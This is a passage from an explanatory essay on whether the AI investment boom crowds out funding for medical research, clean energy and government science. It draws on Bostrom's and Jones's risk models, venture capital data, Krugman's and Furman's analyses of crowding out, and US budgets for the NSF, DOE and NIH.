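He sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. He also writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, put it more simply in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, heading its summary "so we should go for it".

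The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests dominated Bostrom's earlier work. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of everyone's death in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. On the first point, Bostrom wrote in a LessWrong forum discussion under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that this person-affecting stance is the correct one. Someone who gives weight to future people can therefore accept every step of his calculation and still prefer a long delay.

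### A worked example

Bostrom's models compare deaths with the risk of catastrophe and leave money out. The case for spending more on AI needs to consider only the deaths that happen while people wait for cures. About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 60 million a year. If AI brought forward by one year a group of treatments that prevent 1 per cent of deaths, it would save about 600,000 lives.

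The gain comes once, because the treatments would have arrived a year later anyway and would have prevented the same number of deaths every year from then on. The result is the number of deaths multiplied by the share prevented and the years gained, so it changes in proportion to each guess:

| Share of deaths prevented | One month sooner | One year sooner | Five years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
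| 1% | 50,000 | 600,000 | 3 million |
| 10% | 500,000 | 6 million | 30 million |

Nobody has measured the share or the years, and the table shows that plausible-sounding guesses can differ by a factor of thousands. Amodei's forecast would put the answer beyond the table's bottom right-hand corner. Bostrom is more cautious. He doubts that AI just short of general intelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass trials and then reach patients around the world.

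Slow distribution does not necessarily weaken this argument much. Amodei guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years. If AI moves both invention and distribution forward by a year, the total gain is still a full year's worth of prevented deaths, spread over a longer period. But if a shortage of clinics and health workers limits distribution, inventing a cure earlier saves nobody sooner.

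The example also attributes the entire year's gain to AI. If ordinary medical research could have used the same money to bring the same treatments forward by six months, AI would have saved 300,000 more lives than that research. If ordinary research could have brought them forward by 18 months, AI would have saved 300,000 fewer.

### Jones's models of growth and risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled how a society should weigh faster growth and longer lives against the risk of catastrophe. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones starts from the idea that extra income matters less as people get richer, while an extra year of life keeps its value. A rich society should therefore spend a growing share of its income on health and safety, and may even be right to accept slower growth.

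In a 2024 paper Jones applied this idea to AI. He imagined a planner deciding how long to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of human extinction. The answer depends mainly on how fast the value of extra income falls as people get richer. If it falls quickly, the planner soon switches the AI off, because greater wealth is not worth the danger. If the AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts far more risk. Cures can justify a risk that higher incomes would not, so medical forecasts matter a great deal to the case for AI.

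Gilson (2026) reports that Jones has since recommended spending at least 1 per cent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on making AI safer. He starts from the $10 million that US agencies generally use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, removing a 1 per cent chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head of about $86,000. Jones also points to the pandemic, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to fight a disease that killed around 0.3 per cent of those infected.

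Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and the usefulness of safety work. The best level of safety spending averaged just over 8 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending would have achieved nothing. The average is a poor guide to any one case, but Jones is confident that the right figure is far more than anyone spends now.

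Jones recommends spending the $310 billion on reducing AI's dangers, a small category of AI spending, and suggests a tax on AI chips as one way to raise it. A reader who accepts his numbers would move money from data centres to safety research, which some people who cite the harm of delay would resist.

### Whether more spending would bring cures sooner

The harm done by delay justifies, at most, spending that makes treatments arrive earlier. Spending on a data centre used to answer shopping questions does not obviously do that. Amodei would reply that general-purpose AI is the medical tool. He wants it to do nearly everything a biologist does, including designing and running experiments, which requires both a frontier model and enough chips to run millions of copies. Hassabis said in April 2026 that compute was the main bottleneck to general intelligence, according to the Chinese news outlet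 The Paper (澎湃新闻).

That reply holds only if medicine is mainly short of intelligence. Hassabis's remarks in December suggest that it also needs more drug data and faster trials. If he is right, the next billion dollars might bring cures sooner if spent on laboratory tests of how compounds behave in the body than on more chips.

The argument is strongest when it compares AI with no AI. Bostrom's first model includes only two options, an immediate launch or none. But companies and governments usually decide whether to spend a little more or a little less, and the optimists' own statements suggest that such changes have little effect. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it. If so, one more data centre will hardly change when the cures arrive. Bostrom also thinks AI's arrival date is hard to shift. He expects small changes in the length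 of the final pause before launch to matter more than equally small changes in that date.

Their best answer is that even small shifts save many people, about 1,600 for a single day in the worked example. Bostrom adds that taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports probably slow AI slightly, so governments should know whether slowing it is good or bad. This is a fair point, but it needs an estimate of how many days a given sum would gain, and neither he nor Amodei gives one.

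The forecasters also sell AI, which is a reason to discount their confidence. The title of TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) links the forecast to the sale of shares. In a clip transcribed in Reece's *Disease relics* (2026), Amodei goes straight from the end of disease to the kind of company that will have a "license to operate". He acknowledged this problem in 2024, when he explained that Anthropic said little about AI's benefits partly because AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists.

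A forecaster can have a stake in the outcome and still be right. Amodei published his reasons, so biologists can check them, and Bostrom reached similar conclusions about delay without having a company to take public. Leiden also has a stake, since Vertex sells drugs that it developed by established methods. Haggstrom suspects that ambition and glory motivate Amodei more than money does, and outsiders would find that bias even harder to measure.

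In *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said in August that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not delivered. In *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것*, 박 (2026) quotes him as saying that the best way to persuade sceptics is actually to cure cancer, and that most people now find the promise deceptive. In October, Anthropic had six drug-making partners and programmes of its own, including some for rare childhood diseases, but most of this work had not reached human trials. Isomorphic Labs, which had raised $2.1 billion in May, was still preparing its first human trial.

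## Whether the private money would have gone elsewhere

The critics and the optimists both treat AI and medicine as rivals for the same money. On a third view, the companies and investors who pay for AI were never going to pay for cures or conservation. If Amazon had built fewer data centres, it would have kept the cash, bought back its own shares or built more warehouses rather than open a cancer laboratory.

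This is surely right about Amazon's managers, but it leaves open what would have happened to the cash. Shareholders who receive money from a buyback put it somewhere, and some of them own shares in drug companies. AI could also hold back medicine by crowding out other borrowers, even if no investor changed their mind. It is easier to check whether investors have switched to AI, because data firms record which young companies receive money.

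### A bigger pie

Aimee Raleigh (2026), in *Stay Humble*, makes the best case that investors have not switched from life science to AI. Raleigh works at Atlas Venture, which funds new drug companies. Venture firms get most of their money from pension funds, universities and rich families. Raleigh looked at the total that these firms manage, including money they have not yet spent. From 2022 to 2025, it stayed near $200 billion for life-science firms and grew by about 20 per cent a year for all other venture firms, most of which back technology. Raleigh concludes that total venture funding grew, and that technology investors moved into AI while life-science money mostly stayed where it was.

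A biotech investor has more reason to complain about AI than to excuse it, so this view deserves some weight. But American consumer prices rose by about a tenth over those three years, so a steady $200 billion paid for less research at the end than at the start. The pension funds that supply both kinds of firm might also have given life-science firms more if AI had looked less attractive. Raleigh acknowledges having no precise breakdown of where the new money was meant to go.

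The amounts companies received each year are a better test. They come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a joint report by a data company and the American venture industry's trade association. The column for other companies is the total minus the amount for AI companies.

| Year | All US venture deals ($ billion) | AI companies | All other companies | Life-science companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
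| 2019 | 156.1 | 36.0 | 120.1 | 27.2 |
| 2021 | 358.2 | 109.4 | 248.8 | 55.1 |
| 2022 | 236.2 | 73.0 | 163.2 | 41.0 |
| 2023 | 168.8 | 66.2 | 102.6 | 31.3 |
| 2024 | 213.2 | 108.6 | 104.6 | 36.2 |
| 2025 | 339.4 | 222.1 | 117.3 | 36.3 |

Life-science funding fell by 43 per cent between 2021 and 2023. That money can hardly have gone to AI, because AI funding fell by 39 per cent over the same period. Investors were pulling back from young companies of every kind after the pandemic boom, as interest rates rose. From 2023 to 2025 AI funding more than tripled, but life-science funding also rose by 16 per cent and funding for all companies outside AI by 14 per cent. If AI had been drawing on a fixed total, funding for other companies would have fallen.

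NVCA (2026) reports that American start-ups received a record $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and that AI companies took 82.7 per cent of it. Other start-ups received about $89 billion. At that rate they would receive $119 billion over the full year, almost exactly the 2025 figure.

Much of the AI money also came from investors who rarely choose between AI companies and drug developers. In 2025 half of all American venture money went to 0.05 per cent of the deals, or about eight companies. Corporations took part in deals worth $196.7 billion that year, often because they wanted to work with the AI company as well as own part of it. Venture funds raised $108.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of what start-ups received. The rest came from money the funds had raised earlier, or from corporations and other investors.

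However, Ginger Chambless, an analyst at the bank J.P. Morgan, writes in the *Venture Monitor* that a sense of scarcity persisted among start-ups outside AI in 2025, with fewer follow-on rounds and longer waits for money. The table also counts companies that design drugs with AI as both AI and life sciences, so funding for drug companies that don't use AI may have fallen even though the last column rose.

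### Why estimates of AI's share differ so much

The same overlap explains why press reports put AI's share of venture capital in 2025 at anything from 30 to 65 per cent. The lowest figure, almost 30 per cent, comes from an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, though one of its chapters says one-third. The highest, 65 per cent, is PitchBook's and covers only the United States. *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives 61 per cent.

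The IEA and the OECD give similar worldwide totals but define an AI company differently. The OECD puts the total at $427.1 billion. The IEA's figures imply about $390 billion, since the $27 billion that went to energy start-ups was almost 7 per cent of its total. The IEA's *A critical driver of energy progress* counts start-ups that build AI models or the hardware, infrastructure and security systems for them, but not companies that apply AI in other industries. The OECD uses data from the research firm Preqin and counts a company as AI if its category or the keywords in its description indicate AI. It therefore includes firms that use AI to read X-rays, which the IEA leaves out.

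The OECD finds $258.7 billion of AI investment, roughly twice the IEA's amount. The OECD's figures come close to the IEA's when the definition is narrow. AI companies in computing infrastructure and hosting received $109.3 billion, or 26 per cent of all venture capital.

PitchBook's share is higher still, at 88.8 per cent of American venture money in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). This is partly because the biggest AI companies are American. The OECD calculates that American firms received about three-quarters of the world's AI venture money. PitchBook also appears to define AI broadly. The GamesBeat article reports that PitchBook's research director, Kyle Stanford, said the companies it counted as AI included some in healthcare and life sciences.

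The narrow definition is better for judging whether AI takes money from medicine. Investment in a company that uses AI to design cancer drugs is investment in medicine, so counting it as money lost to AI treats a gain for medicine as a loss. The broad figures instead indicate how many start-ups now need to present themselves as AI companies to attract investors.

The global figures are more worrying than the American ones. Worldwide venture investment in 2025 was 47 per cent below its 2021 peak of over $800 billion, but investment in AI was back at its 2021 level, so investment in everything else had fallen by more than two-thirds. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because investors had put unusually large sums into remote work and online medicine during the pandemic. The OECD's data can't show how much of it came from the end of that boom and how much from money moving to AI.

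### Biotech financing through 2026

American life-science companies raised a third less in 2025 than in 2021, but a third more than in 2019. PitchBook (2025) called the third quarter of 2025 the toughest yet for the sector. By 8 September, three weeks before the quarter ended, 221 deals had closed, compared with 374 in the previous quarter.

Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade publication, attributes the weak market to new tariffs, pressure on drug prices, cuts to NIH and layoffs at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of these has much to do with AI. Investors regained some confidence that quarter as drug companies bought more of their smaller rivals, and an interest rate cut in September also helped.

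Funding then recovered strongly. BioPharma Dive (2026) counted more than $9.1 billion of venture funding for biotech companies in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half since 2022. The count covers only companies backed by 26 investment firms that the publication follows. It includes Isomorphic Labs' $2.1 billion deal, without which the total would be about $7 billion. Thirteen biotech companies had sold shares to the public by July, raising $4.5 billion.

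Biotech companies in Britain raised more in the third quarter of 2026 even though venture investment in the country as a whole fell (Barrie, 2026, *UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*). *Biotech venture capital heads for record year* (Healthcare Today, 2026) reports that biotech venture capital rose 44 per cent on a year earlier, though British companies still struggled to raise later rounds and none had listed its shares. Specialist funds also raised money. The European life-science investor Forbion raised $2.6 billion in October, its largest sum yet (Wu, 2026, *Forbion, a prominent biotech investor, raises $2.6B*).

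The recovery in biotech funding has missed the youngest companies. A start-up usually raises a small seed round to test its idea, then a larger series A round to develop it. BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech’s broader recovery in 1H26* (2026) reports that total biotech venture funding rose 22 per cent in the first half of 2026, while seed and series A funding fell 15 per cent to $4.4 billion. The number of these early rounds was the lowest for any first half in ten years. The sum was about the same as in the first halves of 2019, 2020 and 2024, so funding for new companies has returned to an ordinary level after an unusually high one. Wu's *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says* (2026) reports that a trade group in Massachusetts, the centre of the American industry, found that money was slowing for young companies with the riskiest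 science.

This shortage matters because today's seed companies would supply the drugs of the late 2030s. AI may have contributed to it, but investors mention other reasons. They prefer drugs already in human trials, and about two-thirds of the funding rounds BioPharma Dive counted went to companies with such a drug. They can also license promising drugs from China instead of paying to invent new ones. Funding for makers of gene and cell therapies has been low for years, and these companies have faced disappointing sales, worrying side effects and turmoil at the FDA.

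AI has brought some money into medicine. About 24 per cent of the biotech companies that disclosed how much they raised describe themselves as using AI or similar methods, and these companies raised half of the 14 rounds above $200 million, according to BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026). Lazarus (2026), in *AI is reviving tech sectors that VCs had all but forgotten*, credits AI with drawing the top 15 venture firms back to health and biotech at the end of 2025. This claim has decent support for health, where the firms' deals doubled to $678 million in a quarter and several of the companies sell AI tools to clinics. The support is weak for biotech, because the two biotech deals Lazarus names were for heart and lung drugs licensed from Chinese companies.

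Venture capital also funds only part of drug research. Large drug companies pay for many of the big, late trials out of their sales, so they depend less on investors' moods. They were not short of cash in 2026, since buyers agreed to 38 biotech acquisitions in the first half of the year, four of them for more than $10 billion. But a company can buy a smaller company's drug while cutting its research spending.

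### Energy start-ups

The evidence that investors have switched is better in energy. Funding for energy start-ups fell for the third year in a row in 2025, to $27 billion worldwide, and the IEA names competition from AI as one cause. It looked at the 50 largest venture funds that invest in energy, each of which had put more than $100 million into the field since 2020. Of these, 90 per cent had financed at least one AI start-up, and in 2025 they invested an average of $400 million each in AI. They specialised less in energy from 2022, while their AI investments grew. Smaller funds were less likely to switch, perhaps because many have promised their own backers to stick to one field.

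Axios' *With investing, AI's gain may be energy's loss* (2026) points out that this is a correlation, and that only a study of individual deals could show who lost funding to whom. The possible loss is also limited, because these 50 funds supplied only 20 to 30 per cent of energy venture capital between 2020 and 2025. Their share was worth $5–8 billion a year at 2025 levels, so if AI had caused them to halve their energy investments, the missing money would be another $5–8 billion a year.

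Venture funding for electric vehicles and their batteries fell from $22 billion in 2021 to $5 billion in 2025. The IEA calculates that energy funding as a whole would have been nearly flat without this decline. By 2021 buyers could choose from 450 electric car models, and new companies found it hard to compete with established ones. Five young carmakers have gone out of business since 2022 after raising over $6.5 billion between them, and it is hard to blame AI for carmakers' troubles.

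Energy may still have lost some funding to AI, even though its total stayed flat. Investors who gave up on electric cars had $17 billion a year to invest elsewhere, and without AI they might have put more of it into grid batteries or cleaner steel. But comparing shares exaggerates the loss. Energy's share of all venture capital fell from an average of 10 per cent in 2022–2024 to almost 7 per cent in 2025, mostly because AI investment increased the amount of venture capital overall. Energy would have needed about $12 billion more to keep its old share, but investors had not set that money aside for energy.

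Funding for early work, such as testing a prototype, has fallen by 20 per cent since 2022, while funding for growth, which a battery company needs to build its first factory, has fallen by 40 per cent. The IEA warns that many start-ups that could have become competitive will go bankrupt or be sold before they do. It blames higher interest rates and an uncertain economy for the initial fall in large deals, and AI for some of the trouble since.

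AI has raised interest in some kinds of energy because data centres need so much electricity. Seven fields, including nuclear power, geothermal energy and carbon removal, received less than 5 per cent of energy venture funding in 2015–2020 and more than a third in 2025. Large digital companies are among the main backers of these fields. *Nuclear and storage top venture capital energy picks* (Fritz and Mitterrutzner, 2026) also links this shift to AI's demand for power. Conservation has not benefited in this way, because data centres do not need it to operate.

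Start-ups matter for the technologies of the 2030s, but they are a small part of the energy business today. According to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026), spending on clean energy will reach $2.2 trillion this year, about 80 times what energy start-ups raised in 2025, and is still growing in both rich and poor countries. Most of it goes to established technologies such as solar farms, power lines and electric cars. The total gives no sign that AI has stopped clean energy construction, though construction might have grown faster if loans had been cheaper.

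### How crowding out works

AI spending could harm medicine or clean energy by raising interest rates, even if no investor moved money out of those fields. Suppose technology companies borrow an extra $100 billion to spend on data centres. They compete with other borrowers, so lenders can charge more. The companies also need builders and electricians. If most of these workers already have jobs, companies must bid for them, which raises wages and prices. The central bank then raises interest rates, or keeps them high, to hold inflation down.

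At the higher interest rate, some projects are no longer profitable. A developer who expects a laboratory building to earn 6 per cent a year will borrow at 5 per cent but not at 7. When developers cancel such projects, they free the workers and savings that the data centres use.

New spending crowds out other investment only when the economy is close to full employment, meaning that nearly everyone who wants a job has one. In a slump, builders are idle and banks have more savings than borrowers want. New spending then gives people wages, they buy more, and other companies invest to serve them. Economists call this crowding in. After the 2008 financial crisis, many politicians cut government spending for fear of crowding out, although unemployment was high. The Nobel-winning economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026) that these cuts made the slumps worse.

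Higher interest rates do the most harm to projects that pay off slowly. Suppose a drug will earn $100 million in ten years. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that is worth $61 million today, and at 7 per cent it is worth $51 million, a loss of 17 per cent. The same rise in rates cuts the value of an AI chip that earns the same amount in three years by less than 6 per cent. Krugman argues that chips wear out or go out of date quickly, so their buyers care less about interest rates than people who put up buildings do. If AI does raise rates, it could hurt drug companies and wind farms quite badly while barely slowing investment in AI.

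### Krugman's evidence and the 1990s

Krugman thinks AI spending is now crowding out other investment. Unemployment is low, inflation is high, and he argues that AI is the main cause of the recent rise in long-term interest rates. He points out that since the start of 2023, business investment in software and information-processing equipment has risen sharply as a share of GDP, while the share going to all other business investment has fallen. A chart by the financier Steve Rattner shows that construction spending on data centres has also climbed, while spending on housing, offices and factories has dropped. Krugman also mentions shortages of electricity and memory chips, which can hurt other industries even if interest rates don't change.

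Technology booms do not always reduce other investment. In the 1990s American companies invested heavily in computers and networks, and other investment rose as well. A country can invest only what it saves plus what it borrows from abroad, and Krugman's explanation is that foreigners put very large sums into the United States, which covered the technology boom and left domestic savings for everything else. He finds no sign of a similar surge in foreign investment in today's figures. If Americans are not saving more either, extra investment in data centres must mean less investment in other things.

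The argument from savings is sound, but the charts are weaker evidence than Krugman suggests, because two lines that move in opposite directions may have separate causes. Factory building, for example, more than doubled after 2021, partly because Congress subsidised chip and battery plants. It was therefore likely to fall once companies finished those plants.

### What has fallen, and how much

Furman reports that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres dropped from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent in 2026. Adjusted for building costs, spending on factories fell by 22 per cent in a year, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell by 13 per cent. Construction of power plants and other energy facilities, including oil and gas, rose by 6 per cent, some of it probably to supply data centres.

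Like Krugman, he thinks the economy was already at full employment, and he expects higher interest rates to hold back housing in particular. But he finds a much smaller effect on the economy as a whole. He assumes that foreign factories supply about 75 per cent of the extra spending, and nearly 90 per cent of the computers, so most of the money never reaches American workers. He simulated the boom in the Federal Reserve's model of the economy and found that it had raised GDP by only 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying rise in share prices.

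That is hard to reconcile with Krugman's claim that AI is the main cause of high long-term rates. If data centres add little to demand at home, the central bank has little extra inflation to fight. But imported equipment can still crowd out other spending, because Americans have to pay for it. Furman notes that the overall trade balance has barely changed. Imports for AI surged, but the rest of the balance improved by about as much, perhaps partly because of tariffs. The United States has therefore not borrowed much more from abroad to buy its chips, which supports Krugman's contrast with the 1990s.

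By Furman's figures, other private investment had fallen by 0.7 per cent of GDP, or about $235 billion a year, while AI spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its old trend. If AI caused the whole fall, then by this rough estimate a little over half of the extra AI spending displaced other investment, and higher savings must have covered the rest.

AI probably did not cause the whole fall. Companies need fewer offices because more of their staff have worked from home since the pandemic. Developers built too many warehouses during the boom in online shopping. Tariffs raised the price of steel and machinery, and government borrowing keeps interest rates up. But some kinds of investment might have grown without the AI boom, and a before-and-after comparison does not count that lost growth. Half is therefore a plausible upper figure, though not a strict limit.

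Even at that figure, medicine's loss may be modest. The fall from 16.8 to 16.1 per cent is a cut of about 4 per cent. If AI had cut biotech venture funding in the same proportion, start-ups would have lost about $1.5 billion a year. Biotech is more sensitive to interest rates than most industries, but even three times that loss would be $4.5 billion, about an eighth of what the start-ups raised in 2025. Biotech funding rose in the 2026 figures, but most of them cover only the first half of the year, and Krugman was still describing a spike in interest rates in October, so a squeeze may yet appear.

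Share sales could produce one as well. Raleigh doubted in April that public markets could easily absorb listings by OpenAI and Anthropic of $40–100 billion or more each. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion in November, about 18 times what biotech companies had raised from their listings by July. Investors who bought those shares had to find the money somewhere. Such demands will grow if the build-out reaches the $10.3 trillion projected for 2025–2032 in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026).

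Krugman argues that investors' preference for data centres over laboratories does not show that data centres are worth more to the country. One reason is that recent tax changes make taxpayers cover part of the cost of data centres. Another is that companies can waste money, as Meta did when it spent $80 billion on a virtual world called the metaverse and then largely gave it up. But the Meta example also weakens the critics' case, because it suggests that without the AI boom Meta might have spent its cash on another such project rather than on research.

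## Government research budgets and charitable giving

Nobody can observe what Meta would have bought if AI had never taken off. Public research is easier to study because Congress gives each agency a fixed annual appropriation, and the agency has to account for it. If the appropriation stays the same and one programme grows, others must shrink, and two years of accounts will show which ones did. But the accounts don't show why the agency made that choice, or whether the programmes that lost money would have lost it anyway. A charitable foundation must also cut some programmes to expand others if its budget is fixed.

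### A worked example from the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds basic research at American universities. In 2022 it set up a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which supports small businesses and tries to turn research into products. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates how much funding TIP has cost the six older directorates, which cover biology, computing, engineering, the geosciences, mathematics and physics, and the social sciences.

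Congress gave NSF's research account exactly the same amount in 2024 and 2026, which makes the two years unusually easy to compare. The table's approximate figures follow from Widder's percentages.

| Part of NSF's research account ($ million) | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology directorate | 618 | 901 | +283 (+46%) |
| Six older directorates | about 5,400 | about 4,500 | −860 (−16%) |
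| Everything else | about 1,200 | about 1,800 | +577 |
| Whole account | 7,176.5 | 7,176.5 | 0 |

The six older directorates lost money although the total budget did not fall that year. Biology lost 27 per cent, and the geosciences, which include much of the research on climate and oceans, lost 22 per cent. The technology directorate's gain accounts for only a third of the six directorates' combined loss. If they had lost only that amount, shared equally, each would have lost about 5 per cent. Most of the remaining money went to polar research, running the agency and a budget line called Integrative Activities.

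The directorate also funds work outside AI. By law, 41 per cent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses of many kinds. If the same share of its gain went to small businesses and all the rest went to AI, AI would have received about $167 million, a fifth of what the older directorates lost. The true figure could be higher if some of the Integrative Activities money also paid for AI. The computing directorate, which has traditionally funded NSF's AI research, is one of the six that shrank.

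Starting the comparison in 2024 makes Widder's case look stronger, as Widder more or less admits. The technology directorate had about $880 million in 2023 and took the biggest cut of any directorate the next year, so its 2026 budget is only about 2 per cent above the earlier peak. Widder's longer comparison, which starts in 2021, is fairer. Over that period the directorate's programmes have grown by 144 per cent, while those of the six older directorates have shrunk by 17 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

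Congress had intended all parts of the National Science Foundation (NSF) to grow. The law that made the technology directorate part of NSF's mission also authorised $81 billion for the agency over five years, including $61 billion for its other work. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress must provide the money through a separate appropriation. For 2026 the law authorised $17.8 billion, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, so NSF had to fund its work, including the new mission, with about half the planned budget.

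Congress tried to protect the six older directorates by directing that none fall more than 5 per cent below its 2024 level, but all six fell further. *Science* magazine reported in June that NSF was cutting hundreds of programmes by 20 to 30 per cent or more. Staff suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in the technology directorate that pays teams $10–50 million a year for reaching agreed milestones. NSF has not explained the cuts, so this is unconfirmed.

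Some of the research money was delayed for months. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that in July members of Congress asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and that he claimed not to know the details. By late June NSF had made about half as many awards as a year earlier. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* (Van Deelen) cites the tracking project Grant Witness, which counted only an eighth as many new grants as in 2025, with a budget 3 per cent smaller. Delaying a grant hurts a laboratory as much as redirecting it, but AI has not gained from the delay.

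### What the White House asked for in 2027

President Trump's budget request for 2027 favours AI over other research far more openly. It would cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent, from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, and concentrate the remainder on AI, quantum computing and the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for AI in science. It would also cut about $5 billion from NIH.

The Department of Energy is the main public funder of physics and energy research in the United States. Under its proposed budget, its Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, or 13 per cent. The cuts would fall unevenly (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Biological and environmental research would lose 54 per cent, and the department would close a facility that measures how the atmosphere absorbs and gives off heat. Computing research would lose only 1 per cent. A new Office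 of AI and Quantum would get $1.2 billion, largely for three AI supercomputers at national laboratories.

That $1.2 billion is the most direct transfer from clean energy to AI in the American budget. It would come from money Congress had set aside in the 2021 infrastructure law for hydrogen hubs, which are regional projects to produce and use hydrogen as a fuel. Any harm that private AI spending does to clean energy is mostly indirect, but in this case officials named the programme that would lose funding.

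Even so, AI was probably not the reason for most of these cuts. The White House wrote that it wanted to eliminate climate research, which it called a "scam", and it had asked for a 14 per cent cut to the Office of Science the year before. The department was already planning to close the office that ran the hydrogen hubs. An administration with the same views on climate but no interest in AI would very likely have proposed the same cuts, though it might have kept the savings instead of moving some of the money to AI. The NSF request also fits this explanation, since it would cut the agency's budget by $4.8 billion and no AI programme in the request would gain close to that much.

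Congress has rejected most of the proposed cuts. It refused similar cuts for 2026, and NIH's budget rose slightly. For 2027, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, the House committee proposed $7 billion for NSF, a 20 per cent cut, and the Senate committee proposed about $8.83 billion, a little more than in 2026. The foundation campaigns against research cuts, but these figures come from the bills. The Senate committee's report also criticises the administration for ignoring the limits on cuts to individual directorates.

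Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers refused to give the AI and quantum office its $1.2 billion. The Senate committee recommended at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. None of this was law by early December 2026, and agencies were running on a stopgap that kept their 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

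The budget requests still affect science that Congress funds. Congress kept NSF's budget level, but the agency's older directorates lost 16 per cent because officials decide how to divide the account and how quickly to spend it.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In July 2026 Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it. On the same day he told a House committee that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

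Critics concluded from the two statements that the money was going to AI. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* calls the commitments one of the clearest signs that the administration is steering research dollars towards AI projects. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs Genesis, disputes that his office is diverting research funds to it.

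The $5 billion is a poor measure of how much the other programmes lost, because it isn't tied to a single year and some of it is military. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reports that the Department of Defense expected to commit over $200 million in 2026 and more than $1.3 billion after that, which would be about 30% of the total. The Energy Department put in over $250 million for research awards. Some of the money was new, since a 2025 budget law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. Agencies can also count projects that they would have funded under another name, which may include NSF grants to chemists who use machine learning.

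Genesis funds scientific AI, including work on biotechnology and nuclear energy, so money moved there from an ordinary biology grant may still be spent on biology. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in July, or roughly one in 18. The total had reached 297 by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Many scientists therefore wanted to do this work, and the loss to medicine or energy depends on whether the funded projects are better than the ones they replaced. Nobody can tell yet, because most of them are less than a year old.

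Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and similar help. This is one of the few ways the AI boom has added to public research. The help is worth less than $2.5 billion to scientists if they would not have bought those services at the list price.

Asad Ramzanali, who was chief of staff in the White House science office under President Biden, told Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that the $293 million the Energy Department had then offered for Genesis was welcome but came alongside a 55 per cent cut to NSF, which had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. "It's not a competition," Ramzanali said. Under a fixed budget the two do compete, but Congress can enlarge the budget, and Ramzanali's complaint is that it has not.

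The proposed cuts would also hurt AI researchers. Eric Yu, who studies AI at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that many professors there rely on NSF and did not recruit last year. Yu's department began limiting its intake in 2024, before the current administration took office, so the shortage also has earlier causes. Still, a government trying to move money from other sciences into AI would be unlikely to start by halving the agency that trains AI researchers. The administration seems to favour large machines and mission-driven projects over open-ended research in all fields, including AI.

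### Why NIH made fewer new grants

NIH began to turn down many more scientists just as the government embraced AI, and this timing can look like the strongest evidence that AI spending diverts money from medical research. The success rate for research project applications fell from 19 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent in 2025. The number of researchers who won an R01, the standard grant for an independent laboratory, fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. Among researchers who had earned their degrees in the past ten years, the success rate fell from 26 to 19 per cent.

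Much of the fall in new NIH grants came from a change in how the agency pays for them. Its budget had not shrunk, and it spent all of it. A typical grant runs for four or five years, and NIH used to pay for one year at a time. In 2025 it began to pay for many more grants in full at the start. As the campaign group Act for NIH (2026) illustrates, $2 million can cover the first year of four grants that cost about $500,000 a year each, or all four years of one.

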